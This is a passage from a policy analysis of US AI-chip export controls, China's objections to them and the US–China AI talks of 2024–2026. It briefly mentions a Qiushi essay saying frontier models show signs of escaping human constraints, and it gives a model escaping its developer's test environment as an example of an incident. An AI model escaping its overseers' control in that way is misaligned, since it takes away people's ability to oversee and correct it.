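China's commerce ministry immediately condemned the rule as an abuse of export controls, but many of the complaints that mattered in Washington came from other countries. The Carnegie Endowment reported objections from India and Israel, and noted that India's size made it likely to reach its quota quickly. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were outside the top tier. A government could bargain for a larger quota, but BIS had not said what a country would have to do to join the top tier of 18, which made the system look designed to exclude poorer countries permanently.

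Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" disguised as an anti-China measure, according to TechTarget, a technology news publisher. The software company Oracle wanted the US government to "flood the zone" with American products. Brookings, which had less of a stake in the rule, similarly argued that limits on American chips would encourage other countries to build computing systems without them.

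Chinese suppliers were poorly placed to benefit from the US rules, at least at first. Huawei makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, and China wants Huawei's chips for itself. A country that couldn't buy enough Nvidia chips would mostly have had to go without or rent from an American cloud company. The argument that Chinese suppliers could benefit is stronger for the longer run and for models, since Chinese open-weight models are free to download.

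In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, an article by the US law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a formal rescission and a replacement. Neither came for 18 months. The text stayed in the regulations, and exporters had to work out which parts still applied.

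BIS partly answered that question a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. It confirmed that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China still needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they were located, as they had since November 2023. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explained that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only sales that involved no such company. Washington had thus suspended the general limits on third countries but kept the restrictions on Chinese buyers in those countries.

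### Renting instead of buying

The rules still left a large gap. A Chinese company needed a licence to install Nvidia's best chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company, because export controls apply to the delivery of goods and renting is a service. The AI Diffusion Rule would have closed part of the gap. It forbade trusted operators to rent out chips to customers from outside the top tier for training the most capable closed models, though it let them rent out chips for running models. That restriction lapsed with the rest of the rule. In January 2026 Washington set conditions for some chip sales to China itself, and the Federal Register text required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users, but this requirement did not cover data centres in other countries. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote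 Access Rule* later reported that officials were completing a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using such data centres.

BIS (2026) announced the replacement in November 2026 and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The replacement took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments.

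BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. Officials will judge each application on its merits. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see.

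Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million TPP. An H100 has 15,825 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is a little over a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used for V3, so a developer under the limit would need nearly three times as long to do the same job. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share work over a network, to stop operators from splitting one cluster into several. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training a large model but workable for serving customers. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so past deals may be disputed as well as future ones.

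How much the remote-access rule slows Chinese developers will depend partly on how many licences Washington grants. Suppose, for illustration, that losing foreign computing power added six months to the time between Moonshot's major releases. Its lag, which Raschka measured at three months for its latest model, could then grow to as much as nine. If the rule did cause a delay of around six months, it could hold back dangerous open-weight models more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have, without needing Beijing's consent.

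### What came back and what did not

The November rule brings back a smaller version of the tiers. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high there. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. American companies building data centres in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which resembles the old preference for trusted American operators. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls on Malaysia and Thailand would push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. Brazil's place on the list suggests that BIS shares some of that worry.

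Another provision deals with the kind of failure that let TSMC make processor dies for Huawei. Chip factories must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI processor unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives them fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer comes from a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule's quotas have gone, and so has its licence requirement for the middle tier as a whole. Most countries can again buy as many chips as they can afford, provided they do not pass them on or rent too many to Chinese customers. The old rule offered third countries a poor bargain, in which a government could double its quota by signing an agreement. The November rule relies mainly on penalties for helping China. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export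 control system.

The November rule also abolishes the control on model weights. That control had many loopholes, but it was the only part of either rule that treated a powerful model as dangerous regardless of who wanted it. BIS now justifies its restrictions by how countries of concern might use AI, including for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The November rule therefore casts China as the proliferator more clearly than the AI Diffusion Rule did, and is a weaker starting point for a regime that Beijing might one day help to run.

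## How does Beijing describe the controls?

Washington announced the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff report. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for Washington's practice of applying American law to companies abroad, as it does with the foreign direct product rule. The commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition", asked for consultations and warned that it might retaliate.

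Chinese officials have complained for years that Washington is using the controls to contain China, abusing the idea of national security, and obstructing the governance of AI. Washington could address the security complaint by narrowing the controls, and the governance complaint by giving China a share in writing the rules. It could address the containment complaint only by giving up its attempt to stay as far ahead of China as possible.

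### Containment

In texts for an international audience, Beijing usually makes this charge without naming the United States. The fullest example is *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office on 27 November. In it the government accuses "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority, and "a handful of countries" of cutting supply chains and restricting developing countries' peaceful use of technology "in the name of nonproliferation". It blames a "small yard with high fences" mentality, nearly the phrase Sullivan had used to reassure people that Washington would guard only a few technologies. On 4 December 2026 Guo condemned attempts to build a "technological iron curtain" (科技铁幕), according to Wan and Cao's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*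 (2026).

American officials have given the charge some support. Sullivan and McGuire spoke of the largest possible lead, which must look much like containment from Beijing. Sullivan later called the measures narrow, but Chinese officials see AI as a broad field. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published in English, opens by calling AI a key driving force of the current technological revolution and of industrial change. If that is right, falling behind in AI would also set a country back in most other areas.

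### National security as a pretext

China's commerce ministry regularly accuses the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". Its spokesman used the phrase on 28 November 2024, when a new round of chip controls was expected within days (*MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)*). The ministry used almost the same words in September 2025, when Washington added Chinese semiconductor and biotechnology companies, among others, to its trade blacklist. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, it also accused the United States of "bullying practices". On 4 June 2026, it objected to Washington's plans to close loopholes in the chip rules, as Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026) reported. In July, when American officials threatened sanctions over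 distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused them of "weaponizing" science and technology.

The charge that Washington overstretches national security implies that security can justify some controls. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) wrote in its *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* that "necessary export control measures" help nonproliferation and that states have a sovereign right to control dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China also has its own export control law and, since December 2024, a single list of controlled dual-use items. The two governments therefore agree that a state may withhold dangerous goods, but disagree about which goods and for what purpose. The commerce ministry's formula includes no test for telling a proper control from an abusive one, so it is hard to know whether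 any restriction on AI chips would satisfy Beijing.

### Obstructing the governance of AI

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made this charge in its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, issued on 18 October 2023. The initiative opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Washington had published its second round of chip rules the day before, but officials had probably already drafted the initiative, since Xi Jinping launched it at a long-planned summit.

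The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) is harsher than the official English translation. It applies the word 恶意, "maliciously", to both the obstruction of other countries and the disruption of the supply chain, and the translation omits the word both times. The English version therefore makes an accusation about methods but not about motives. The initiative is still official policy, and China (2025) submitted it again in November 2025 to a United Nations panel on science and technology.

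In the July 2025 *Action Plan*, the government calls AI an "international public good". This is nearly the opposite of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison of AI chips to enriched uranium. Someone who thinks of AI as a public good will want reasons for every restriction, rather than for every sale, as someone who compares it to uranium would. The white paper applies similar thinking to military AI. In one passage, the government calls for an international mechanism to govern AI in war and says it wants to remove "deliberately created sci-tech barriers" so that all countries can develop technology for peaceful purposes.

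Part of the 2023 initiative would suit a nonproliferation regime. It calls on states to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals, who are also the main targets of the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. But it also calls on states to make AI technologies available on open-source terms. Publishing the weights of a model dangerous enough to keep from terrorists would be unsafe, and the initiative does not address this conflict. This obstacle to a Chinese role would remain even if Washington lifted all its chip controls.

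### The resolution on peaceful uses

Beijing has also taken its case to the UN General Assembly. In 2021 it proposed a resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security*, which Kristin Huang of the South China Morning Post described as the first arms control resolution China had ever put forward. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 sponsors, among them Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Syria, but not India, Brazil or South Africa. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN's record of the resolution (2021). The states in favour made up about 60% of those that voted yes or no, and 40% of all UN members.

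The UN General Assembly adopted further versions in December 2022 and December 2024. In the 2024 text, which has the same title, member states reaffirm that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace, and add that no one should abuse the right to peaceful uses in order to proliferate. They also express concern about "undue and increasing restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology, especially to developing countries, and about attempts to impose such restrictions through nonproliferation arrangements. The operative part only urges states not to keep restrictions that are incompatible with their obligations and encourages them to keep talking. The text does not define "undue", and Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

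Huang reported that the United States was among the 55 states that voted against the first version of the resolution in committee. In the 2024 working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responds to objections. It says "a certain country" argues that export controls affect less than 1% of world trade and that officials refuse only a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The ministry replies that the 1% consists of the most advanced equipment and that most refusals fall on developing countries. It also denies that the resolution would weaken existing nonproliferation arrangements or a state's right to control its own exports. It says the real threat to those arrangements is the American wish to rebuild COCOM, the Cold War embargo committee.

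Beijing has the stronger argument about percentages, because advanced chips could be a tiny share of world trade and still matter enormously to a buyer with no substitute. Its claim to speak for developing countries is weaker, since it depends partly on counting China as one of them, but Washington has strengthened that claim by extending its chip rules to countries such as Brazil and Indonesia.

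The 2024 text mentions neither AI nor chips, but Beijing now applies it to both. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reported that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a fourth version on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December. Guo presented it that day as a response to a widening technological gap between rich and poor countries as AI advances. Wan and Cao report that it passed with a high vote but give no figures.

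China first proposed the resolution almost a year before the October 2022 chip controls. Washington had already cut off Huawei by then, but the complaint is clearly broader than the present dispute, and Beijing would probably keep making it if the dispute ended. In the working paper, the ministry also writes that the right to peaceful use is part of every state's right to development, not a by-product of meeting nonproliferation obligations. That claim bears directly on any trade of chips for safety commitments. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a state would earn access to chips by passing inspections. Beijing could sign such an agreement without renouncing its principle, but it would have to pass inspections to get something it says it is already entitled to.

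### Arms control as a tool of the stronger side

Many Chinese strategists are also cautious because they believe powerful states use arms control to preserve their advantage over weaker ones, according to Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment. McGuire's remark about how Beijing sees the end of the Soviet Union is a cruder version of the same account. On this view, a state that is behind should catch up before it negotiates, and China is so far behind in compute that a freeze at present levels would look like a trap.

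The white paper's nuclear sections fit this description. In them, China says it will join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", after the countries with the largest arsenals have made deep cuts. It also says that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions matters more at present than openness about numbers. An AI agreement on the same lines would begin with American cuts in compute and ask China for a statement of policy rather than inspections to count its chips.

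But China does accept intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By its own count, it had received 701 by the end of 2024, including 508 at civilian industrial sites, and it says that it has received more than any other member. The convention bans chemical weapons for everyone, so inspections do not expose China as the weaker party, as they might in a nuclear agreement. This suggests that Beijing objects less to inspectors as such than to rules that would keep it in second place.

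Chinese experts writing about AI combine this distrust with concern about the technology. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article about the debate around President Trump's visit in May 2026, summarises the views of several. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" review or compliance systems defined by the United States alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and cloud services. Six months later, the remote-access rule restricted cloud services. But Cai also wanted the two countries to exchange reports of safety incidents and methods for testing models.

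Others put more weight on the shared danger. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that talk of an AI race encourages mistrust and weakens the incentives for safety. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrow ones on subjects such as AI that gives non-state groups new means of attack. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to bring other countries into an effective system of governance. This argument, made in Beijing while the controls were in force, is close to the case for making the two countries co-guarantors of a nonproliferation regime.

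The most striking warning came from a source closer to the leadership, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi. "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", an essay it published in November 2026, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026). Qiushi's main readers are party officials, and Beijing doesn't need to convince them that it is responsible, so the essay is better evidence of real concern than a UN speech would be. But officials who take the danger seriously might still prefer tighter control at home and a faster effort to catch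 up to working with Washington.

### A grievance or a condition?

None of the main texts formally makes cooperation on AI conditional on ending the controls. The 2023 initiative objects to coercive measures and offers to work together against terrorists, but it does not link the two. The white paper and the Assembly resolution also object to export controls, but neither names anything that China will withhold while they last.

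Chinese officials have stayed open to cooperation on AI despite their objections to the chip controls. China attended the first official AI talks in 2024 and complained about the controls there. On 19 May 2026 Guo said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together on AI's development and governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The day after Washington announced the November rule, Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that the two governments were still expected to hold their dialogue on AI safety. A day later Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to her *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

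Beijing does set conditions in trade talks. In November 2025 Washington suspended for a year a rule that extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. The commerce ministry welcomed the pause and proposed further talks, as MLex's *China welcomes US pause on export-control 'affiliates rule,' seeks further talks* (2025) reported. Stan describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, in which Washington refrains from new technology controls and China keeps supplying critical minerals. Guo was probably referring to that bargain when he said that the November rule "runs counter to the consensus reached between the two sides". So far Beijing has demanded relief from the controls in return for minerals and left AI safety out of the exchange.

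Attending talks commits Beijing to little, though, and no one has yet asked it to police other countries' access to AI. The texts do contain something close to conditions for a regime of that kind. The Assembly resolution says that "multilaterally negotiated, universal, comprehensive and non-discriminatory agreements" are the best way to deal with proliferation, and the 2023 initiative calls for equal rights, opportunities and rules. A regime that kept China under embargo would not meet these standards.

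The NPT also sets unequal rules, and it gives China the privileged status of a nuclear-weapon state. Yet in the white paper Beijing defends the treaty's authority and calls for its universal application. Its real condition for an AI regime is therefore probably narrower than its stated one. It could accept unequal rules that privileged China, but not rules that treated it as a proliferator, as the current controls do.

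Official texts cannot show whether Beijing means what it says about AI risk, or whether it would drop its complaints in return for chips, and some of them give grounds for suspicion. On 22 June 2026 China put ten American entities on its own list of restricted export destinations. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) justified this on grounds of national security and nonproliferation, and in the same sentence called it a response to an American list of Chinese military companies. This closely resembles the practice it condemns in Washington. In the white paper, China also asks much more of others than of itself. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, notes that the paper extends arms control to AI and technology controls, which the earlier papers of 1995 and 2005 did not cover. But Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025) points out that it contains no commitment to limit any specific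 weapons system.

Beijing's double standards do not make its grievance false. Washington also has several reasons for its export controls and gives the most respectable one first. The texts show that Beijing has consistently objected to export controls since at least 2021 and has kept that objection separate from its offers to cooperate on AI. A promise that required China to give something up, such as a promise not to release a dangerous open-weight model, would be stronger evidence of sincerity, but neither the 2023 initiative nor the white paper contains one.

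## Have US–China AI talks gone ahead despite the controls?

American and Chinese officials held AI talks in 2024 and 2026 while the controls were in force, and the two presidents reached their latest understanding three days after the US tightened the chip rules. So far the talks have produced two statements about human control of weapons, a partly designed channel for reporting incidents, and promises to meet again.

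### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, a month after the second round of US chip rules. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after which each government published its own account and there was no joint statement. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected strongly to US restrictions on their AI industry, including the chip controls.

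Both governments acknowledged that AI carries serious risks and needs some form of global governance, but they disagreed about the form. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, while the United States spoke only of building a global consensus. They did not agree on any joint project or rules.

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, blames mismatched delegations in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). He writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. He adds that Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety that year.

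Singer's contrast oversimplifies a little. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side through its North America department, but the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator also took part. The American side was led by the National Security Council and the State Department, neither of which is a technical body. Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, the Chinese diplomats who brought up chips probably didn't think they were changing the subject, since chips were the biggest AI dispute between the two countries.

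Six months later, Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima. The White House announced that both sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two leaders had not formally said this before. The declaration is political and includes no way to check compliance. Neither side gave up much by making it, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. There is no sign that either leader tied it to chips, and the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory the following month.

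The talks then lapsed. Many observers expected President Trump to revive them, but his administration showed little interest at first. The two governments' dealings on AI were mostly about chips and compute.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House made no formal announcement at the time. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on any "when we are competing with each other".

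Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, was more definite, telling CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". This nonproliferation aim is close to the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* and is probably the clearest that either government has stated for these talks. Bessent did not say what either country would do to achieve it.

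Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI. The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Beijing may still have had them in mind. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged that China was hoping to head off new tariffs and export controls and to buy time (CSIS, *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, 2026).

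Specialists who assessed the visit for DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University publication, were unsure how much the new channels would achieve, and officials did not use the AI channel until four months later. In the meantime, American officials threatened sanctions over distillation in July. On the 24th of that month, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI, as Wen and Ma (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*.

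### AI joins the trade talks

The dialogue began in New York in September, during the eighth round of US–China trade talks. Bessent led for the United States and Vice Premier He Lifeng for China. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI safety problems, according to Lawder and Slodkowski (2026) in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*. The alerts were to cover incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

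On 24 September China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The ministry named He and Bessent as the two leads for AI, according to state broadcaster CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Diplomats had run the earlier talks in Geneva outside that mechanism.

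The officials handling the AI talks use the same mechanism to negotiate tariffs, investment and the trade truce. If the two governments ever wanted to trade chips for safety commitments, the people with authority over much of the bargain would already be negotiating with each other. Bessent's department, for example, helped write the November rule on remote access, and he has voiced disagreements with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions.

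But the setting also exposes the AI dialogue to trade quarrels. The truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapsed, the AI talks could end too. Neither man is a specialist in AI or arms control. In 2024 Washington wanted a dedicated channel on AI risk, while Beijing preferred to discuss the subject as part of the wider relationship. The 2026 arrangement is closer to what Beijing wanted.

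Xi met Trump at the White House on the day of the commerce ministry's statement. In Xinhua's account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi said the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" (而不是相互设防). He called for more dialogue on risks and benefits, joint efforts to prevent misuse, and continued human control of the technology. The quoted remark was probably aimed at the controls, but the account contains no mention of chips or export restrictions and no condition on the dialogue.

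The two governments published different accounts of the result. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the administration's new name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while the Chinese text called these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews staff report, quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying "in November 2026". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", so its absence from the Chinese text is a little odd.

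The missing definitions matter, though the difference in names probably doesn't. Stan notes that the American text does not define an incident. It could be a model that escapes from its developer's test environment, a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese open-weight model, or only something that one government mistakes for an attack by the other. A government that wanted to keep an embarrassing failure to itself could easily decide that the agreement didn't cover it.

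Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump, however, said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that this dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Washington has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

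Kratsios may have been thinking more of the United Nations than of a deal between two powers. But a nonproliferation regime has to bind third countries, and it would be hard to design one that did not count as global governance. Soviet and American leaders did not object in principle to global governance when their countries drafted the NPT, so on this point the United States itself is now further from being a guarantor than it was in the 1960s.

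CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the visit. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their militaries, and analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That is useful, but it has more to do with avoiding war than with controlling who gets powerful AI.

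### Shenzhen and the November exchange

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and the incident channel to let each alert the other directly. He warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries. Another ChinaTechNews report, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), notes that he promised nothing that would slow AI development.

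A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By then the US had announced the remote-access rule, despite China's protests.

Trump and Xi met for an hour at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

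It is hard to tell how much further the understanding goes, because Bessent spoke at one moment of "any military decisions" and at another of major operations. If it covers only major operations, a drone could still choose its own target in a small engagement, and much of the present and near-future use of military AI would not be covered. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but gives no terms, and Bessent's account contains nothing so general. Until one of the governments publishes a text, it is safer to assume that they agreed only on the military understanding.

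*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the disagreements that the meeting left unresolved. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence. This suggests that chips came up, though he did not say so directly. He said that competition had nothing to do with an agreement that humans must approve major military operations. In the same interview, he said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

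It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there, so either government could count the summit as that exchange. By early December, neither appears to have announced or described a separate meeting of officials. By contrast, China's commerce ministry reported that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and said that a working group on agriculture would soon follow. If AI officials had met and agreed on anything, one of the governments would probably have said so.

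Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts need final approval, and the truce expires less than a month after the summit. Neither side has announced an AI agreement for the meeting. Washington does not want the G20 to govern AI, so anything new on AI would probably come from the two presidents' own talks rather than from the wider summit.

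### What the agreements restrain

None of these agreements is a treaty, and no outsider can check whether either government is keeping them. The two statements on weapons are a modest form of arms control because they limit how the United States and China may use AI. The incident channel obliges the two governments, at most, to share information. Under these agreements, both countries may still train models of any size, sell or give them to anyone, and release the weights for download.

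The talks do not involve third countries. Bessent's aim in May of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups came closest to what a co-guarantor would do, but it has not become a commitment. The September announcements mention only exchanging views on "risks and benefits". Xi's call for joint action against misuse overlaps with Bessent's aim, so the two governments may be fairly close in principle. But to act on that aim, Beijing would have to restrain Chinese companies that publish their best models, and Washington does not seem to have publicly asked for that.

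The talks show that China will discuss AI safety while it is under embargo. But every agreement so far has required little of either side, and a government may accept such an agreement even with a rival it deeply resents.

### Why the results are thin

Some of the gaps exist because the talks are new. Officials started work on the incident channel only in September, so it is not surprising that they had no staff or definitions for it by November. The science of testing is also young. Singer points out that tests for extreme risks are mostly unstandardised in both countries, and that a model can change after its release as its developer updates it and users discover new abilities. Officials can hardly agree on a limit without a common way to measure it. They also have to be careful about what they share, since the methods that expose a dangerous ability in a model can help someone else use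 it.

However, the talks' newness is a poor excuse for the rest. They are new mainly because the two governments let them drop, and 28 months passed between Geneva and New York.

There is more direct evidence of American reluctance. Trump said in May that guardrails are hard to combine with competition, and gave much the same reason in September. Kratsios ruled out a large class of agreements before the dialogue had properly begun. Both men would have to approve a limit on American AI, and they have said they don't want one. China could not have obtained a cap on capability from them even if it had no grievance about chips.

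US reluctance to accept a binding limit comes from the same wish to stay ahead that motivates the chip controls. Either a binding limit or unrestricted chip sales would shrink the US lead, so an administration that refuses one is likely to refuse the other.

Chinese reluctance is harder to document, because Beijing praises dialogue in nearly every statement. But it has reasons to prefer talks without results. If CSIS is right that China is buying time and hoping to forestall new controls, meetings serve its purpose even if they achieve nothing else. Beijing also dismissed an AI industry proposal to slow down as fearmongering, according to Stan, which does not suggest much willingness to accept limits. Still, Chinese interest in the dangers has grown since Geneva. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks, which produced results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic,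 described as similar to his company's. Indifference to the risks may help explain the failure in 2024, but it explains less about 2026.

The controls are the remaining possible explanation for the talks' limited results, but the dates do not fit a simple version of it. If each tightening made Beijing less willing to agree, the results should have shrunk as the rules grew stricter. Instead, the understanding on military AI came within days of the remote-access rule. A partial loosening brought no visible progress either. In 2026 Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, perhaps 750,000 chips in all. Hardly any had arrived by July, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September. The loosening is a weak test, since Washington had not asked for safety commitments in return and Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, it does not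 support the idea that more chips alone would produce better talks.

The controls more plausibly affect what the talks cover and what Beijing will agree to. They shaped the agenda in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation spent part of the only official AI meeting in two years on chips. They also give Beijing a ready reason to refuse if Washington ever asks for a major concession. Washington has asked for so little that such refusals would not show up in the talks so far. There are also no earlier talks for comparison, because every official AI meeting between the two governments has taken place since the controls began in October 2022. American unwillingness to accept limits on AI seems to better explain why the talks so far have produced none.

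## What could China withhold from others, and do the controls change that?

When Bessent said in May that he wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, he assumed China had something to withhold. It does, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models. China might eventually be able to withhold AI chips from third countries too, but it can't yet make enough for itself. It already dominates the supply of several critical minerals, which gives it leverage over Washington but very little over anyone trying to acquire dangerous AI.

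### Open-weight models

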